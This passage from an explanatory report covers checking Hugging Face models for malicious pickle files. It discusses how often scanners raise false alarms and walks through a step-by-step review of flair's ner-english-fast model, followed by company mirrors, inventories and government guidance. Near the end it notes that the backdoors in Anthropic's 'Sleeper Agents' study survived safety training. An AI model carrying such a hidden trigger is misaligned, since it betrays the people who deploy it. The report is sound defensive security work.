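Some of the flagged models are very unlikely to be attacks. The one mentioned most often, 976 times in 350 repositories, is a tiny test model made by Hugging Face. The flagged model with the most descendants is YOLO11, published by its developer, Ultralytics. DITTO's developers had found that a YOLO11 model used `getattr` only to fetch part of its own detection code.

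The total also looks too high to be a count of attacks. MalHug found about one malicious model in 7,700. At that rate, about 260 of the roughly two million models on Hugging Face at the time would have been malicious. MalHug surely missed some, but all 16,977 flags could be correct only if it missed more than 98% of the malicious models.

A mention doesn't prove that anybody loaded the flagged file, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. One project they name, the text-processing library Spark NLP, offers its own converted copy of a model with nearly the same name (Spark NLP, 2025), so its mention could be a credit to the original. Another project, Activepieces, names the `lxyuan` model in a TypeScript file. TypeScript can't load a PyTorch pickle file by itself, so the code probably sends text to a model running elsewhere.

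The `lxyuan` repository also has Safetensors weights, which Transformers loads by default instead of pickle files. A developer who loads the model in the usual way with a recent version of Transformers would therefore probably never open the flagged pickle file.

The researchers looked more closely at the loading code for 289 of the flagged models and found 553 places where it matched the conditions for the flagged problem. In 272 of these, the developer had used a function that the study counts as having no safeguard. In another 261, the developer had turned off an available safeguard or not set it.

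The number of dangerous calls is probably lower than the study suggests. The 261 cases include calls that leave `weights_only` unset, which PyTorch has treated as "on" since version 2.6, and Transformers calls without `use_safetensors`, which still choose Safetensors if the repository has it. The 48 places where developers set `trust_remote_code=True` are harder to discount, because developers had to turn that setting on themselves.

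Nobody asked the developers why they used flagged models. False alarms may be part of the reason, since all 21 "unsafe" files that DITTO's developers checked by hand were harmless. Some developers may have written their code before the scanner flagged the model, or never gone back to the model's page.

Tools such as pip-audit warn developers when a project uses a version of a Python package with a known flaw. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models, and suggest that the download function should display the warning. More people would then see it, but if most warnings were wrong, developers would soon get used to dismissing them.

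### A flagged model that turned out to be harmless

`flair/ner-english-fast`, the flair library's named-entity recognition model, contains imports that Hugging Face's scanner marked as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues read the operations in the model's pickle file, checked them against flair's source code, and judged the model harmless.

They mention this review only briefly, as an example of work that PickleBall could save. A company that wanted to use the model would need to take several more steps. Most of those steps would each have stopped at least one of the attacks of 2025 and 2026.

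| Step | Do Kellas and colleagues report it? | What would stop the review |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the publisher | No | Flair's own pages lead to a different account |
| 2. Pin a version | They list the commit they tested | The downloaded file's hash doesn't match |
| 3. List the files | No | An unexplained script, or a weights file far too small for the model |
| 4. Scan | Yes, using Hugging Face's result | A call that starts a command line |
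| 5. Explain every import | They read the operations but publish no list of explanations | An import that the model has no use for |
| 6. Compare with the library | Yes | An operation that flair's code doesn't account for |
| 7. Restrict loading | Yes, with PickleBall | A blocked call that nobody can explain |
| 8. Run in a sandbox | No | A new shell, or an attempt to read the fake key |
| 9. Record the decision | No | Nobody will take responsibility for later versions |

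#### The publisher

The reviewer starts with sources outside Hugging Face. Humboldt University of Berlin's *The Flair NLP Framework* confirms that a research group there develops flair. The library's PyPI page has a table of models with links to their model cards. If those links lead to the `flair` account on Hugging Face, the reviewer has the right publisher.

The repository's change history is less useful for this. Hugging Face's *ner-english-fast* (2021) shows a copy of the model under another account, `syndi-models`, but the history still lists the original author, `alanakbik`, because it was copied along with the files. There is no sign of malice, but an impostor could copy the history in the same way.

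Both accounts have commit 0f03b85, so their versions at that commit are the same. Any later change by `syndi-models` would need its own review.

#### The version

Kellas and colleagues tested commit f75577b. This code downloads the weights file from that version without loading it:

```python
from huggingface_hub import hf_hub_download

path = hf_hub_download(
    "flair/ner-english-fast", "pytorch_model.bin",
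    revision="f75577be7dbb6f47ea7681664560349e870aef18")
```

Hugging Face also publishes a hash for each large file. For example, *Update for flair v0.14.0*, the record of a change to one of flair's models, gives the new file's SHA-256 hash, beginning `e9ee40a6`, and its size, 419,080,819 bytes. The reviewer computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the published one.

Another flair model, `ner-multi`, shows why pinning matters. Kellas and colleagues tested it at commit 9e5dc17. According to Hugging Face's *ner-multi*, the default version later became efbff75, with the note "Revert to earlier model". The weights file is still called `pytorch_model.bin`. Someone who read about the test and downloaded the model without pinning the commit could get a file the researchers never tested.

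#### The files and the scan

The older version 0f03b85 of Hugging Face's *ner-english-fast* repository has five files. The 257 MB `pytorch_model.bin` holds the model. The other four are the README, a training log, a table of training results and a small settings file for Git. The repository has no Python files or chat template, so `pytorch_model.bin`, a pickle file, is the only file that can run code during loading. The reviewer still has to check the README for instructions to run or install something.

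Hugging Face labelled the pickle file in this version "unsafe" and listed 21 imports. The label is a reason to continue to the next step. An import such as `os.system` would have ended the review at this step, because finding names does not require running system commands.

#### The 21 imports

The table explains the older version's imports, which include `getattr`.

| Imports | What the model needs them for |
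|---|---|
| `int`, `OrderedDict`, `defaultdict` | Python's ordinary whole numbers and containers |
| `FloatStorage`, `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, `_rebuild_parameter` | Rebuilding PyTorch's arrays of weights |
| `Linear`, `Dropout`, `Embedding`, `LSTM` | Standard PyTorch parts of a neural network |
| `dtype`, `ndarray`, `_reconstruct` | Rebuilding arrays from the NumPy library |
| `Word2VecKeyedVectors`, `Vocab` | A table from the gensim library that gives each word a list of numbers |
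| `StackedEmbeddings`, `WordEmbeddings`, `FlairEmbeddings`, `LanguageModel`, `Dictionary` | Flair's own classes for representing text and numbering items such as labels |
| `getattr` | Fetching a named part of an object |

The first 20 have an obvious purpose in a model that processes text. The reviewer still has to check their full names, because a short name is not enough to identify them. `flair.data.Dictionary` belongs to flair, but a class called `Dictionary` from an unknown package could do anything.

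The reviewer needs to check `getattr` further. Python writes a call to it when saving an object's method, so the call may be harmless. The reviewer disassembles the file with `pickletools` to find out which object `getattr` receives and which part it fetches. A method of one of flair's classes would be fine, but if the call fetches `system` from Python's `os` module, the reviewer should reject the model.

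Each version needs its own list of imports. Hugging Face's *English NER model* shows 19 imports for an early version of `ner-english`, a larger relative of this model. Hugging Face's *ner-english* shows only six after a July 2024 update that removed gensim. Five are ordinary parts of Python and PyTorch, and the sixth is `flair.data.Dictionary`. The update made the model easier to review, but an attacker who took over the account could just as easily add an import.

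#### The library

The reviewer next looks up each flair class in the library's source code, starting with `SequenceTagger`, because the model's instructions use `SequenceTagger.load` to load the model. If `SequenceTagger` stores a `Dictionary` of labels, the import of `Dictionary` makes sense. The reviewer also reads any code that runs when Python creates or restores these objects, because a class with a harmless name can contain a dangerous method.

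A class's module path can change for innocent reasons. The early `ner-english` file refers to `flair.embeddings.StackedEmbeddings`, and the `ner-english-fast` file refers to `flair.embeddings.token.StackedEmbeddings`. A reviewer who can't find a class should check older versions of flair before suspecting the model.

The comparison is reliable only if the copy of the library is safe. In 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics' package for YOLO models. Nguyen and colleagues report that the attackers changed the files that download and load models. A YOLO model compared with that copy could have passed while the library infected the computer. The reviewer should therefore read the version of flair that the company will install, and pin that version too.

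#### Loading and running the model

PyTorch's weights-only loader rejects this model, but PickleBall loads it. Kellas and colleagues also used PickleBall to load the flair models and ran them on larger collections of test sentences. The results were the same as with ordinary pickle, and PickleBall raised no security errors.

A team without PickleBall could force PyTorch to use the weights-only loader and permit the few missing functions one at a time. This is realistic for a file like the updated `ner-english`, which has six imports, but permitting `getattr` for every file would be unwise. Converting the model to Safetensors would take more work.

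Next, the reviewer loads the file in a sandbox without network access and runs the model on a few sentences, such as "Maria Keller moved from Leeds to Oslo." The model should mark one person and two places. For comparison, the reviewer can trace another flair model that the company already uses.

An attempted connection needs an explanation, though it may only be flair or another library checking for an update. The trace should show which process tried to connect and to what address.

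#### The record

A decision is of little use to a colleague who can't tell which file it covers or what the reviewer checked. The record for this model might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | `flair/ner-english-fast`, commit f75577b, with the hash of the weights file |
| Software | The exact versions of flair and PyTorch |
| Warning | Suspicious imports, with the reason for each one |
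| Loading method | PickleBall with the policy for flair |
| Approved use | Finding names in customer emails, on a server without internet access |
| Responsible person | The reviewer and the head of the team that uses the model |
| New review | If the model, flair, the server's access or the use changes |

The company should also review the model again if Hugging Face disables the account or someone reports a security flaw in flair. An annual review would be easier to schedule, but it could come eleven months after a malicious update.

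### Sharing the cost of a review

Kellas and colleagues say it would take a lot of work for every user to repeat the manual review for every model, but they don't say how long their review took. If a review takes one working day and 20 teams in a company want the same model, separate reviews would take 20 working days.

Much of that work is also useful for other models. All 18 flair models in the study depend on the same library, so a reviewer who has read flair's loading code for one can approve the next more quickly. It makes sense to review a company's most-used libraries before individual models.

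The 20 teams can share one review through an internal mirror, a server that stores the company's own copies of approved models. Developers download from the mirror, and the company blocks direct downloads from Hugging Face on machines that hold anything valuable. If `flair` deleted its account or changed the model, the copy on the mirror would stay the same.

A mirror can also spread a mistake. If the reviewer approved a malicious file, all 20 teams would get it from a server they trust. Developers will look for ways around the mirror if approval takes three weeks. A company can reduce the temptation by offering a sandbox where developers can try an unapproved model the same day.

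The company also needs an inventory of which models and versions run where. Without one, it would have to search its code for the model's name when a model turns out to be malicious. The Adelaide study shows that this search is unreliable because developers often pass the name through variables and functions, and a program may assemble it only when it runs. Searching for file hashes would also find renamed copies.

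The inventory should include each model's parent. If someone finds a backdoor in a Qwen model, the company has to check its own fine-tuned versions as well, even if their names no longer include "Qwen".

### What official guidance asks

The most directly relevant government guidance is *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). The Centre revised and expanded it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026).

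The guidance asks organisations to use formats that can't run code, turn on weights-only loading, prefer reputable publishers and check hashes or signatures. It also asks them to keep a registry of approved model versions, test each new version before approving it and maintain an AI bill of materials. Organisations should treat everything from the web as untrusted, even when the publisher is reputable.

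This advice is sensible, but parts of it are optimistic. The document says that safe formats and loading methods rarely have significant downsides. That is true of most large language models, but PyTorch's default settings may block the models of a team that relies on flair. The document also suggests fine-tuning or pruning a model to disrupt malicious changes. This may remove some of them, but the backdoors in Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper survived safety training.

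The guidance is not binding. It lets each organisation decide which measures to prioritise and refers technical staff to other documents for details. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* names several of those documents.

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to identify and manage the risks of their AI systems, including those from outside suppliers. NIST also has a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which the joint guidance uses to classify risks.

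OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes lists of the most important risks in machine-learning systems and language-model applications. Developers can use these lists as checklists, but OWASP cannot enforce them.

ETSI, a European standards body, goes further on poorly documented models. In TS 104 223, its baseline specification for AI security, it asks a company that uses one to justify the choice in writing and assess the risk. A record like the one for `ner-english-fast` would cover much of this. This specification is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

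Contracts are probably the quickest way to make such advice binding. The joint guidance recommends writing security requirements into agreements with AI suppliers. A bank could require a supplier to name every model in its product, with the version and file hash, and to report any change before installing it.

### How much review is enough

A company can't spend a day reviewing every model an engineer wants to try. How deeply it reviews a model should depend on what the machine running it can access and what people will do with the model's answers.

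A student who tries `ner-english-fast` on public news articles, in a disposable virtual machine with no passwords, needs to do little more than check the publisher, look at the file list and read the scan results. If the file contains malware, the student can delete the machine. An engineer who loads the same file on a laptop with keys to a company's cloud account needs to complete every step up to the sandbox run, even for a five-minute test, because a malicious pickle file can copy the keys in seconds.

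What a model is used for can matter more than the machine it runs on. Suppose a hospital wants the model to find patients' names in records so that it can remove them before sharing the records with researchers. An isolated server would stop malware from sending the records out, but it would not help if the model missed a name. The hospital would have to test the model on its own records, with names from all the communities it treats, and have a person check a sample before sharing any records.
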